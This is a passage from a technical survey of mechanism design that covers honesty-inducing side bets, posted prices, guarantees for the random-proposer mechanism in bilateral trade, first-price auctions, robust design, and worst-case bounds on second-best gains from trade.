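The mechanism can add a $1 bet, in which Jill pays Jack $1 if their reports match and he pays her $1 if they differ. If Jill is honest, she reports $80 half the time and $200 half the time, so the bet averages zero for Jack whatever he reports, and he still wants to be honest. The same goes for Jill. But if both always report $80, Jill loses $1 every time, and she would do better to report $200.

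Honesty is now the only equilibrium:

1. Suppose Jill reports $200 less than half the time. A Jack who values the paint at $80 then reports $80, since both the bet and the risk of overpaying push him that way. He therefore reports $200 at most half the time.
2. A Jill who values the paint at $200 then wants to report $200, because the bet doesn't favour $80 and painting would benefit her. But then she reports $200 at least half the time, which contradicts step 1.
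3. Suppose instead that she reports $200 more than half the time. A Jack who values the paint at $200 then always reports it, so Jack reports $200 at least half the time. A Jill who values the paint at $80 would then never report $200, which is another contradiction.
4. So Jill reports $200 exactly half the time, and Jack's only best reply is honesty. Hers is then honesty too.

In general, Whitmeyer sets aside one report for each agent and pairs as many of the rest as possible with reports of other agents. If agent i's report a is paired with agent j's report b, agent i receives a multiple of

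(1[i reports a] − pᵢ(a)) × (1[j reports b] − pⱼ(b))

and j pays a multiple of the same amount. Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and p is the probability of the type under the prior. The expression averages zero whenever the other agent is honest. With very large stakes, the bets outweigh everything else, and agents can be in equilibrium only if they make each report about as often as honest agents would. Because types are independent and values are private, an agent cares only about how often the others make each report. Facing honest frequencies, the agent does best to be honest.

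The proof also requires that honesty be strictly better than lying in the original mechanism. The designer can ensure this by using, with a tiny probability, a lottery instead of the rule, where the lottery slightly favours the outcomes each agent reports preferring. She also pays everyone a small subsidy so that nobody drops out.

### Does this cover the second-best trade?

Sometimes a smaller change is enough. In Myerson's example, where the seller's value is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100, the best plan lets an eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability 5/6. At that probability, an eager seller does equally well whether honest or claiming to be reluctant. The plan therefore has another equilibrium, in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, and the average gain falls from $33.33 to $25. If the designer lowers the probability to 0.83, an eager trader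 strictly prefers honesty, and a reluctant one still loses by claiming to be eager. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and the average gain is $33.30, a loss of 3 cents. The buyer's payment still equals the seller's revenue in every case.

Breaking a tie is not enough in the bicycle example, because its no-trade equilibrium does not depend on a tie in the honest equilibrium. Whitmeyer's theorem doesn't apply directly to values that can fall anywhere in a range, but it does apply if the buyer and seller round their values to whole dollars.

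The side bets average zero for a trader who knows their own value and expects the other to be honest, so the participation constraint still holds. But a trader can lose money on a particular occasion, even if no sale takes place.

The designer can fund the subsidy by giving up a few more trades. Requiring a gain of $26 instead of $25 leaves a surplus of about 37 cents per pair of traders and lowers the average gain from trade from $14.06 to $13.87. A smaller increase would leave a smaller surplus, so the designer can get as close to $14.06 as she likes while balancing the budget on average.

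Balancing the budget in every case is harder. In Whitmeyer's construction, one agent's bets grow in proportion to a number K and everyone else's in proportion to K². If K is 100, one side of a bet may receive $100 while the other pays $10,000, or the reverse, and an outsider has to absorb the difference. The proof uses the unequal stakes to handle reports that have no partner. When there are two agents with equally many types, every report that needs a partner has one, and the same steps work with equal stakes. So a buyer and a seller with equally many possible values can balance the budget in every case, as Jack and Jill do with their $1 bet.

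The theorem does not limit the size of the payments. A $1 bet is enough in the room example because a person who leaves the bad equilibrium loses nothing apart from the bet. When people would strictly lose by leaving a bad equilibrium, the bets have to outweigh that loss, so the payments may be impractically large, as with Crémer and McLean's bets.

### Communication that never makes anyone worse off

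A mediator without money can sometimes offer a weaker guarantee, relative to what would happen without the mediator. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) studied situations such as price competition, where each firm raises its price when it expects its rivals to raise theirs. Each firm has private information about its demand or costs and reports it to a mediator, who then privately recommends a price to each firm. Firms can lie to the mediator, ignore the recommendation, or both.

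Dai and Merotto proved that, in every equilibrium with a mediator, every type of every firm does at least as well as without one. A firm's freedom to ignore the mediator isn't enough to guarantee this, because a firm that ignores its recommendations still faces rivals who follow theirs.

The proof compares honest reporting with reporting a type drawn at random from the prior. If a firm reports at random, its rivals' prices are on average the same as without communication, but the firm may learn something about them. Suppose the firm's best price is $10 plus a quarter of its rival's price, and its profit at that price is half the square of the price. If the rival always charges $20, the firm charges $15 and earns 112.5. If the rival is equally likely to charge $12 or $28 and the firm knows which, it charges $13 or $17 and earns 114.5 on average. The random report is thus at least as good for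 the firm as no communication, and in equilibrium honesty must be at least as good as the random report.

The guarantee often matters little, because useful communication may be impossible. If the firms' private information is about costs, every equilibrium is the same as without a mediator. A firm with high costs should charge more, but it gains less when other firms charge high prices, so the mediator can't reward it for admitting its costs. If the information is about demand, communication can help, but only if some firms may have very low demand. With two firms, no production costs and the price responses above, the lowest possible demand must be less than a fifth of the average.

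Even then, whenever sharing information would raise the total payoff, that total stays strictly below what a mediator who could see the types would achieve. The payoffs are the firms' profits, so the guarantee doesn't extend to their customers. The guarantee can also fail if large swings in rivals' behaviour are harmful enough in themselves.

### When the guarantee holds

In the table, the guarantee holds if every equilibrium is at least as good as the recommended outcome.

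| Situation | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Fails, unless nobody makes weakly dominated bids |
| Efficient strategyproof rule for a yes-or-no decision, with unrestricted values | Fails for every such rule |
| Efficient payments for a decision that can vary smoothly | Holds if the best choice is never at an extreme and nobody can alter others' payments without altering the decision |
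| Median vote on a location, without payments | Fails |
| Everyone knows how many people have each type | Holds with suitably mild punishments |
| Three or more people with private values who avoid weakly dominated messages | Holds with extra messages, if nobody randomises |
| Three or more people who may use any message | Holds for the intended rule if someone can credibly expose every harmful joint lie |
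| Direct mechanism without payments | Can fail even when one extra message would make it hold |
| Independent private values, finitely many types, unlimited payments | Holds for a mechanism arbitrarily close to the second best |
| The same with a limit on payments or a continuous range of values | Unknown in general |
| Mediated communication between firms that match each other's prices | Holds only relative to no communication |

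## When the designer does not know what people believe (1987 to 2026)

The second-best rule for the bicycle works only if the designer and both traders agree on the prior. Blocking every trade with a gain below $25 is best when both values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the payments that keep people honest depend on the same assumption. If the designer uses the payments from the double auction's linear equilibrium, the price is a third of the sum of the two reports plus $16.67. Suppose the buyer hears that the seller is moving abroad and values the bicycle at $0. He would pay $46.67 if he reported his true value of $90, but he can claim $25 and still get the bicycle for $25.

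The economist Robert Wilson objected to this kind of dependence in 1987. Traders know the rules of trade, he wrote, but theorists also assume that traders know one another's probability estimates, know that the others know them, and so on. Economists call facts known in this way common knowledge. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, quote his conclusion: "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

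Designers have followed Wilson's advice in two ways. Some use only strategyproof rules, under which beliefs don't matter. Others write rules that don't depend on the prior and let the traders use whatever they know about each other.

### Posted prices

For a single buyer and seller, strategyproofness leaves little choice. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that if a rule must be strategyproof, voluntary and balanced in every case, it is essentially a posted price. Somebody names a price in advance, and the two trade if both accept it. The argument is short when the rule doesn't use chance:

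1. The price a buyer pays can't depend on his own report, or he would pick whichever report got him the bicycle most cheaply. In the same way, what a seller receives can't depend on her report.
2. Take any two pairs who trade. The buyer with the higher value must also trade with the other pair's seller, because a higher value never costs a buyer a trade under a truthful rule.
3. This third trade has the same buyer as one pair and the same seller as the other. By step 1, and because the buyer's payment equals the seller's receipt, all three prices are equal.

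The designer may also draw the price at random before the traders report. Other rules become possible if the mechanism may keep some of the money. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) presents one with higher average gains than any posted price.

Under a posted price the traders need no beliefs about each other, but the designer still has to choose the price. McAfee showed in 2008 that the share of the first-best gains a posted price achieves is at least the smaller of the buyer's and seller's probabilities of accepting it. If the buyer values the good at b and the seller values it at s, then at a price p the gain b − s is the buyer's part, b − p, plus the seller's part, p − s. The average first-best gain is therefore at most the sum of the two parts' averages, counting negative values as zero. The posted price secures the buyer's part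 whenever the seller accepts, and the seller's part whenever the buyer accepts. So if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, any price between the medians secures at least half of the first-best gains.

When the seller's median value is above the buyer's, every posted price may secure only a small share of the first-best gains, even if the designer knows the prior, as Blumrosen and Dobzinski proved. Suppose the buyer's value is at least $t with probability e⁻ᵗ, up to a maximum of $20, and the seller's is at most $t with probability e⁻⁽²⁰⁻ᵗ⁾. For every t from 0 to 20, the probability that the seller's value is at most $t and the buyer's is at least $t is e⁻²⁰, so the first-best gains are $20 × e⁻²⁰. At any posted price, the two trade with probability e⁻²⁰, and each gains less than $1 on average when they do. The price therefore secures less than a tenth of the first-best gains, and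 the share keeps falling if the $20 range grows.

Trade is worthwhile for only about one pair in 23 million here. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues showed in 2017, according to Hartline, that the share a well-chosen price can guarantee falls only with the logarithm of how rare such trades are.

### Truthful rules that ignore the prior

Hartline proves that when the designer must fix the rules before learning the prior, no truthful mechanism, with or without lotteries, can guarantee even 1% of the gains. The mechanism has to be truthful, voluntary and free of deficits on average under every prior, including those in which both values are certain.

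1. If the prior says that the seller's value is certainly s and the buyer's certainly b, an average over types is just the result for that one pair. The mechanism must therefore be strategyproof, voluntary and free of deficits for each pair separately.
2. Suppose it guarantees a positive share of the gains. Then every pair with b above s must trade with positive probability. Let ρ be the lowest of these probabilities, and consider a pair (s, b) that trades with probability ρ.
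3. The buyer could claim a value barely above s. He would still trade with probability at least ρ, and would pay at most about s each time, because a buyer who really had that value could not be made to lose. Honesty must therefore give him at least ρ(b − s).
4. By the same reasoning, the seller must gain at least ρ(b − s).
5. Together they need 2ρ(b − s), but the trade creates only ρ(b − s), and nobody covers the difference.

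If the designer draws a price evenly from $0 to $100, a seller who values the good at $20 and a buyer who values it at $90 trade 70% of the time, but a seller at $60 and a buyer at $61 trade 1% of the time. If the prior puts all its weight on the second pair, the rule achieves 1% of the possible gains from trade, and the share is even smaller for pairs whose values are closer together.

### Letting one of the traders set the price

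The random-proposer mechanism also does not depend on the prior, but the trader chosen by coin flip to propose can use their beliefs about the other trader when choosing the offer.

The mechanism's guarantee of half of the second-best gains comes from a long proof that Brüstle, Cai, Wu and Zhao published in 2017. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2021), in *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism*, record a much shorter one by Ilya Segal in a footnote:

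1. No truthful and voluntary mechanism gives a seller more on average than the right to name a take-it-or-leave-it price. The same is true for a buyer.
2. So a proposing buyer gains at least what he would gain in the second-best mechanism, and so does a proposing seller.
3. The second-best gains from trade are the sum of those two amounts. Each trader proposes half of the time, so the mechanism secures at least half of the sum.

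In the bicycle example, a proposing buyer gains $8.33 on average, compared with $7.03 under the second-best mechanism. The proof leaves out the other trader's gain, which here is another $4.17.

The guarantee covers every equilibrium in which people accept offers that benefit them and refuse offers that don't. The double auction has no such guarantee, because its traders may settle on prices at which nobody trades.

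Half is also the most that the mechanism can guarantee. Suppose everyone knows that the buyer values an object at $100, and the seller accepts an offer of p dollars with probability 1/(100 − p), for prices up to $99. Every such offer gives the buyer $1 on average, so he may as well offer $0. One seller in a hundred accepts, and the average gain from trade is $1. If the seller proposes, she asks for $100 and they always trade, so the average gain is 1 + ln 100, or about $5.61. Tossing a coin to decide who proposes gives an average of $3.30, or 59% of the second best, which here equals the first best. If the buyer values the object at $1 million and the acceptance probability is 1/(1,000,000 − p), the figure is 53%, and it approaches a half as his value grows.

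A designer who knew the prior could just let the seller propose in this example. But Babaioff and colleagues found priors for which even the better choice of proposer achieves at most three quarters of the second best.

### A quarter of the first best, and then more

Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang were the first to prove that the random-proposer mechanism also guarantees a fixed share of the first best, showing that it always gets at least 12%. Hartline and Wang (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade*, give a simple proof that it gets at least a quarter.

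Fix the buyer's value v and rank all possible sellers from lowest value to highest. Let c(q) be the value of the seller at rank q, where q runs from 0 to 1, and let x be the rank at which the seller's value reaches v. The first-best gains are the area between c(q) and v, for q from 0 to x. The price m = c(x/2), which half of the sellers with values below v would accept, divides this area into the buyer's area above m and the seller's area below it.

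1. If the buyer proposes, he could offer m. He would trade with probability x/2 and gain v − m each time. The buyer's area is at most x(v − m), so he gets at least half of it.
2. If the seller proposes, she could ask for the value of the seller at twice her rank, c(2q). Averaged over her possible values, this gives her at least half of the seller's area.
3. Her plan in step 2 doesn't depend on v, so it works on average over all buyers. The prices that the two actually choose must do at least as well as these.
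4. Each proposes half of the time, so together they get at least a quarter of the whole area.

For a buyer who values the bicycle at $80, the first-best gains average $32. The cut at $40 divides them into the buyer's area of $24 and the seller's area of $8. On average, the buyer earns $16 by offering $40, and the seller earns $8 by doubling her rank, which here means asking for twice her value.

Step 3 requires the two values to be independent. If they were correlated, the seller's ranks would change with v, and no single plan would work against every buyer.

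A sharper version has the seller divide her rank by some number λ below 1 instead of doubling it. She then gets a share 1 − λ of the first-best gains, except for the area belonging to sellers with ranks between λx and x. The buyer's own options limit that area. He could offer c(q) and earn q(v − c(q)), so if u is what he earns from his best offer, v − c(q) is at most u/q. Adding this up over the ranks gives at most u × ln(1/λ). Repeating the argument with the roles swapped, and combining the two results, shows that the mechanism always secures a share of at least

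(1 − λ)/(1 + ln(1/λ)).

This is largest when λ is about 0.318, where it is also about 0.318. Fei had reached that figure in 2022.

Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, raised it very slightly to 1/π. Two months later, Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, reached 1/e, or 36.8%. They also rank the buyers, from the highest value down, and shrink the region of worthwhile trades along both rankings. The two shrinking factors always multiply to 1/e, and a random draw decides how to divide the shrinking between buyers and sellers. The edges of the smaller region give a price for each seller to ask and each buyer to offer. Averaged over the draw, proposers who use these prices earn exactly 1/e of the first-best gains, and they earn at least as much with their best prices.

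Bei and colleagues proved the result for markets with many buyers and sellers and limits on who may trade together, using a generalised form of the mechanism. The figure of 1/e is exact for such markets, but the true figure for one buyer and one seller is still unknown.

Over the same period, researchers have lowered the upper bound on the share of first-best gains that the mechanism can guarantee, by looking for priors that lead proposers to demand as much as possible. Babaioff and colleagues refuted the natural guess that the mechanism always secures at least half of the first best. In their example, values are whole dollars from $0 to $1,000. The buyer's value is at least $m with probability 1/m for m up to 999, and the seller's values are the mirror image. Nearly every buyer who can afford it offers $1, and nearly every seller asks for $999. The first-best gains average 1.40 cents and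 the mechanism gets 0.69 cents, just under half.

Cai, Gupta, Li and Mehta used an AI-guided search to find a worse prior. Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, then took a bad prior and replaced its lowest seller value with a tiny copy of the whole distribution. They repeated this many times so that the losses at each scale add up.

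| Result | Year | The mechanism always secures at least | For some priors it secures no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babaioff and colleagues | 2021 | | 49.5% |
| Deng and colleagues | 2022 | 12.2% | |
| Fei | 2022 | 31.78% | |
| Cai and colleagues | 2026 | | 48.2% |
| Jo | July 2026 | 31.83% | 46.0% |
| Bei and colleagues | September 2026 | 36.8% | |
| Shang and Chen | October 2026 | | 43.7% |

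Liu and colleagues proved that the second best never falls below 50%, so a designer who knows the prior can sometimes do strictly better than the coin toss.

### First-price auctions

The rules of a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, also don't depend on the prior. The bidder who values the object most sometimes loses, but the welfare loss is limited in every equilibrium. The second-price auction has no such limit, and Tom could win an object in equilibrium that is worth $1 to him and $10 to Rosa.

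Hartline's review gives a simple argument for a limit of one half when values are independent:

1. A bidder with value v could bid v/2. Let P be the probability that all rivals bid less. The bid then earns P × v/2 on average.
2. The highest rival bid is v/2 or more with probability 1 − P, so it averages at least (1 − P) × v/2. The two amounts add up to at least v/2, and the bidder's equilibrium bid earns at least as much as v/2 would.
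3. So each bidder's gain plus the average highest rival bid is at least half of that bidder's value. The highest rival bid is never more than the winning bid, which is the seller's revenue.
4. Apply step 3 to each bidder in the cases where that bidder has the highest value. The bidders' gains plus the revenue, which together make up total welfare, come to at least half of the first best.

If the bidder in step 1 chooses a suitably randomised bid instead of v/2, the guaranteed share of welfare rises to 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Jin and Lu's *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022) shows that the exact guarantee is 86%. Typical losses are smaller than this worst case. In Vickrey's example, where one bidder's value is publicly known to be 0.8, the auction loses about 2.6% of welfare.

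The guarantee fails when people bid for bundles. Suppose ten objects are for sale, ten bidders each want a different one and value it at $1, and two more bidders each want the whole set and value it at $1. The set of compatible bids with the highest total wins. If the two big bidders each bid $1 and the small ones bid nothing, no small bidder can win profitably alone, so this is an equilibrium. It produces $1 of welfare, while selling the objects separately would produce $10.

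### The revelation gap

The random-proposer mechanism shows why the revelation principle fails when the rules must work for every prior. To turn it into a truthful mechanism, the designer would have to calculate each trader's best offer, which depends on the prior.

Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, proposed measuring the loss. For a given set of mechanisms, let R be the largest share of the second best that any of them guarantees under every prior. The revelation gap is

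1 − R(truthful mechanisms)/R(all mechanisms).

A gap of 0 means nothing is lost by considering only truthful mechanisms. For one buyer and one seller, R is 0 when only truthful mechanisms are allowed and at least 1/2 when all mechanisms are allowed, so the gap is 1, the largest possible.

Feng and Hartline's own case is an auction among bidders with limited budgets. Suppose two bidders can each spend at most $1, their values are spread evenly from $0 to $5.50, and the goal is to give the object to the person who values it more, without paying anyone. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. In equilibrium, bids rise with value for values up to $2, and anyone with a higher value bids the full $1. When both bidders have values above $2, a lottery decides who wins.

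Some lottery of this kind is unavoidable, because people with high values can't show how high they are. The range of values it should cover depends on the prior, and in the all-pay auction the bidders' own bids determine that range. Eric Maskin had shown in 2000 that the result is the best possible for a broad class of priors. Feng and Hartline proved that no truthful mechanism with fixed rules can guarantee more than 99% of that welfare, and that one such mechanism guarantees at least 1/e (about 37%). The best truthful mechanism with fixed rules therefore loses between 1% and 63% in the worst case.

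Comparing truthful mechanisms with all others is harder if the traders know the prior, because the designer could ask them for it. For example, the buyer and seller might each write down the prior along with their own value. If the two priors match, the designer runs the second-best mechanism for that prior, and if they differ, the seller keeps the bicycle. Neither gains by misreporting the prior alone, so an honest equilibrium achieves the full second best.

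Both participants could also report the same false prior, but more elaborate mechanisms deal with that. Choi and Kim (1999) and Caillaud and Robert (2005) built such mechanisms for public goods and auctions, respectively. Hartline takes these results as a sign that something is wrong with the model, since nobody expects eBay to ask its users for a probability distribution. He points out that the two gaps above don't depend on this issue. In trade, truthful mechanisms guarantee nothing, whatever the alternative is, and in the budget example the ordinary all-pay auction is already the best possible.

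### Is a strategyproof rule the cautious choice?

Many economists responded to Wilson by insisting on strategyproof rules. Chung and Ely found this puzzling, because a designer who isn't sure what people believe should presumably ask more questions, about their beliefs and their beliefs about others' beliefs, and end up with a mechanism more complicated than a strategyproof rule.

In 2005 Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris gave one justification for requiring strategyproofness. They considered mechanisms whose outcome may depend on people's values but not on their beliefs. In the simplest case, the reasoning resembles the first step of Hartline's proof. If honesty must be optimal whatever a person believes, it must be optimal for someone who is certain of what the others will report, whatever those reports are. With private values, this condition is strategyproofness. Chung and Ely note that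 the argument suits a designer who wants efficiency but not a seller who wants revenue, because the seller may profit from making payments depend on beliefs.

They therefore asked whether a cautious seller should still choose a strategyproof auction. In their model, she knows how often each combination of values occurs but has no idea what the bidders believe, and she judges an auction by its average revenue under the worst possible beliefs. In their example, the first bidder values the object at $4 or $9 and the second at $5 or $11, with these probabilities:

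| | First bidder: $4 | First bidder: $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Second bidder: $11 | 30% | 10% |
| Second bidder: $5 | 30% | 30% |

The best strategyproof auction sells to the second bidder for $11 whenever he has his higher value. Otherwise it sells to the first bidder for $9 if she has her higher value, and the seller keeps the object if she doesn't. The seller earns $7.10 on average, regardless of what anyone believes.

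To earn more, the seller could offer bets like Crémer and McLean's. When the first bidder's value is $4, the second bidder's is $11 half of the time and $5 otherwise. Suppose the first bidder wrongly believes the chance of $11 is 40%. The seller could pay her $1 if the second bidder's value is $5 and collect $1.20 from her if it is $11. When her value is $4, she expects to gain 12 cents from the bet, and the seller expects to gain 10 cents.

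But suppose a first bidder who values the object at $9 correctly puts the chance at 25%. She makes no profit in the auction, so she claims a value of $4 to get the bet, which is worth 45 cents to her. Counting both types, the seller loses 12 cents on average. Chung and Ely show that with these beliefs no other mechanism beats the strategyproof auction either.

They prove this in general when virtual values are well behaved, so that raising a bidder's value never makes the seller want to sell to someone else. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2017) extends the result to some cases in which one bidder's information affects another's value. When virtual values are not well behaved, Chung and Ely found an example in which a revenue-maximising seller would not choose a strategyproof auction, whatever she thought the bidders believed.

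Tilman Börgers replied in 2017 that having the best worst case is a weak recommendation for a mechanism. As Carroll (2019) summarises the point in *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms*, a strategyproof mechanism can have the best worst case and still be dominated by another mechanism. In *Undominated Mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) define one mechanism as dominating another if it does at least as well in every scenario the designer considers plausible and better in at least one.

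Suppose, for instance, that a seller has three bidders and lets the first two bet with each other on the third one's value, for a fee of $1 each. If they agree about how likely a high value is, they don't bet, and the seller earns the same as she would without the offer. If one thinks a high value is 70% likely and the other thinks it 30% likely, each expects to gain $4 from a $10 bet at even odds, so both pay the fee. The third bidder has no stake in the bet and still reports their value honestly.

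A posted price for the bicycle has the same weakness. Suppose the price is $50 but the seller may lower it before the buyer answers. Everyone who would have traded at $50 still trades, the buyer never pays more, and the seller cuts the price only if she expects to gain. If she values the bicycle at $0 and believes that the buyer's value is spread evenly from $0 to $60, she asks for $30, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if she is right. This rule isn't strategyproof, because her best price depends on what she believes, but it does at least as well as the fixed price whatever people believe.

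Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, proved something similar for votes. When voters may have any preferences, the only strategyproof rules in their setting are random dictatorships, and some other rules improve on these whatever the voters believe. Börgers and Li (2017) call a mechanism strategically simple if people can choose well using only their beliefs about others' preferences and confidence that others will act sensibly, without guessing what others believe about them. All strategyproof mechanisms qualify, and so does the posted price with an optional discount.

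Carroll also considers the money people may spend to gather, reveal or hide information when a rule rewards knowing about others. He cites evidence that parents in Boston gathered information on other families' school choices, and that England dropped a similar admissions system partly because it forced parents to play an "admissions game". A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to do any of this.

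Carroll tested the argument on one buyer and one seller with two possible values each. Myerson's example, in which the seller values the object at $0 or $80 and the buyer at $20 or $100, fits this model. Carroll judged a mechanism by the gains from trade minus what the buyer and seller spend on information, in the worst case over all the ways they might acquire, reveal or conceal it.

The best strategyproof rule lets the seller choose between a price of $20 and a price of $80 with only a one-in-four chance of a sale. Its average gain is $31.25 when all four combinations are equally likely. Carroll proved that no mechanism has a better guarantee in that case.

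The answer changes when the eager types, the $0 seller and the $100 buyer, are both rare, say with a probability of 10% each. The best strategyproof rule then guarantees $3.25, out of a first best of $4.60. Alternatively, the seller could choose a price of either $20 or $80, with no lottery. Without any spying, a $0 seller asks for $20, because the buyer would accept $80 only one time in ten. An $80 seller asks for $80, so every worthwhile trade takes place.

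A seller whose value is $0 and who learns by spying that the buyer's value is $100 would ask for $80. A buyer with a value of $100 gains $26 on average if the seller doesn't know his value and at least $20 if she does, so he would pay up to $6 to keep it secret. In the worst case he pays the full $6, and the overall average gain falls by 60 cents to $4.00, which is still more than the strategyproof rule guarantees.

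In this example, the two-price rule is better whenever both eager types have a probability below 20%, and the strategyproof rule is better otherwise. Carroll proved that when each side has two possible values, one of these two rules always has the best guarantee. The worst case is a kind of extortion, in which damaging information comes out unless someone pays to stop it.

Carroll's result relies on people correctly predicting what their spying will cost. If they could be wrong, someone might expect to learn the other person's value for free and end up paying a million dollars, and only strategyproof rules would be safe.

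## The exact worst case for trade (2016 to 2026)

When the buyer's and seller's values for the bicycle are evenly spread, the second best achieves 84% of the first-best gains, but the loss is larger under some other priors. At the start of 2026, theorists knew only that the second best's worst-case share was between 31.7% and 73.6%. The lower bound holds because the random-proposer mechanism guarantees 31.7%, and the second best does at least as well as any particular mechanism.

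The upper figure is 2/e, which *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* credits to a 1989 article by Leininger, Linhart and Radner and a 2016 paper by Liad Blumrosen and Yehonatan Mizrahi. The priors for which every posted price performs badly, where values become rarer as e⁻ᵗ over a $20 range, also lead to this figure.

1. Apart from the rare people at the ends of the range, the buyer's virtual value is $1 below his value and the seller's virtual cost is $1 above hers. A trade with a gain of $x therefore changes the budget by x − 2 dollars, so trades have to gain about $2 on average.
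2. Gains of $x occur roughly in proportion to e⁻ˣ. If the designer blocks all trades below some minimum gain, the rest gain about $1 more than the minimum on average. The minimum therefore has to be about $1.
3. Trades with gains above $1 produce about 2/e of the total gains.

With the $20 range the share is about 75%, and it approaches 2/e as the range grows.

### At least one half

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues determined the exact worst case. When values are independent and nonnegative and the first-best gains are finite, the second best achieves at least half of those gains, and no larger share holds for every prior.

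Their proof begins with four simplifications.

1. **Rounding.** Round every buyer's value down and every seller's value up to a grid. A truthful rule for the rounded values also works for the real ones, with gains at least as high, and the first best changes by at most two grid steps. It is therefore enough to consider values in whole dollars.
2. **A price on the budget.** Put a price λ on each dollar of the budget, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's method, and let a rule's score be its gains from trade plus λ times the money it leaves over. The second best equals the highest score that any rule can reach, at whichever λ makes that score lowest. So it is enough to find, for every λ, a rule that scores at least half of the first best. This rule may run a deficit.
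3. **Correcting the seller's values.** The score charges each trade the seller's value plus λ times her virtual cost. For some priors this charge falls as her value rises, which would favour trading with the more reluctant seller, and a truthful rule can't do that. Averaging the charge over such stretches removes the problem. Liu and colleagues then construct a new seller prior that produces the averaged charges. It leaves the best score unchanged and never lowers the first best, so a proof for the new prior covers the old one.
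4. **Choosing the rule before the buyer's prior.** One rule that scores well against every buyer prior would be enough. By the minimax theorem, a standard result on zero-sum games, such a rule exists whenever each buyer prior has a good rule of its own, so this demand loses nothing.

A prior could put all its weight on a single buyer value, so the rule must pass a separate test at each value. The score from trades with that buyer, minus λ times the rents they require, must be at least half of the first-best gains. The test involves only buyers with that value or less, so Liu and colleagues build the rule from the lowest buyer value up. At each value they start with the trades from the value below. If the test fails, they raise the chance of trading with the lowest-cost seller, then the next lowest, until the test passes.

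In their example, λ is 1 and the seller's value is $0, $1, $2 or $3, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A buyer with value $1 can gain only from the $0 seller, so the first-best gain averages 10 cents. Each such trade scores $2, which is the $1 gain plus the $1 the designer can collect by charging the buyer $1 and paying the seller nothing. If this buyer and the $0 seller trade a quarter of the time, the average score is 0.1 × 0.25 × $2 = 5 cents, half of the first best.

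The first best for a buyer with value $2 is 40 cents, so the target is 20 cents. Trading with the $0 seller with probability x yields 40x cents. But this buyer could claim a value of $1 and gain $1 whenever that claim leads to a trade, so he needs a rent of 0.1 × 0.25 × $1 = 2.5 cents. The test holds when 40x − 2.5 = 20, which gives x = 9/16.

| Buyer's value | Half of the first-best gains | Chance of trading with the $0 seller | Chance of trading with the $1 seller |
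|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.05 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $2 | $0.20 | 9/16 | 0 |
| $3 | $0.50 | 31/32 | 0 |
| $4 | $1.00 | 1 | 11/32 |

### Why the filling never fails

Each trade with a low-value buyer raises the rents of higher-value buyers, so passing one test makes the later ones harder to pass. The process would fail if it ran out of sellers whose values are below the buyer's, or reached a seller whose charge is so high that more trade lowers the score. Liu and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. They suppose the process fails for some seller prior and take a case that fails in the fewest steps.

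1. Once a test holds exactly, the rest of the process depends only on how far the filling has gone and on the probabilities of the remaining seller values. The earlier history no longer matters.
2. Being further along is worse, because more trade means more rents. If the process fails from one position, it also fails from any position further along, given the same remaining sellers.
3. Delete the lowest seller value above $0 and shift the others down. Liu and colleagues show that the shortened process either fails or gets at least as far along as the original.
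4. By step 2, the shortened process then fails too. But the original was the shortest failure, which is a contradiction.

The figure of one half comes from the start of the process. If the charge for the $1 seller is so high that trading with her cannot help, trade with the $0 seller alone has to pass the test. In the worst case, the required chance of trading with the $0 seller is the target share times a number that approaches 2 as λ grows but always stays below it, so with a target of one half, the required chance is always below 1.

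*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gives a shorter proof. Like the 1/e proof for the random-proposer mechanism, it ranks buyers and sellers and shrinks the region of worthwhile trades, here by multiplying the buyers' ranks by one random factor and the sellers' by another. When λ is 1, the two factors are the sine and cosine of a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and trading only inside the shrunken region scores on average at least 2/π, or 63.7%, of the first best. The share falls as λ grows but stays above one half. These rules may need a subsidy when λ is small and leave a surplus when it is large, so some rule in between balances the budget, and its gains are at least half of the first best.

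The same proof shows how much an outside subsidy helps in the worst case. A subsidy worth 1% of the first-best gains raises the guarantee from 50% to at least 56.6%, and one worth 10% raises it to about 73.5%. Guaranteeing the full first-best gains takes a subsidy equal to those gains, which is also what the simplest Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule costs.

### Markets that lose half of the gains

To show that no larger share is possible, Liu and colleagues constructed priors with a lump of sellers at the lowest value and a lump of buyers at the highest. In one case, the buyer's value is at least $b with probability 1/√(1 + b), up to a maximum of $100. About one buyer in ten values the good at exactly $100, and half value it below $3. The seller's values are the mirror image, so about one seller in ten values the good at $0 and half value it above $97.

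The virtual values show how each kind of trade affects the budget.

| Trade | Gain | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $0 seller and $100 buyer | $100 | +$100 |
| $0 seller and $80 buyer | $80 | −$82 |
| $10 seller and $90 buyer | $80 | −$284 |

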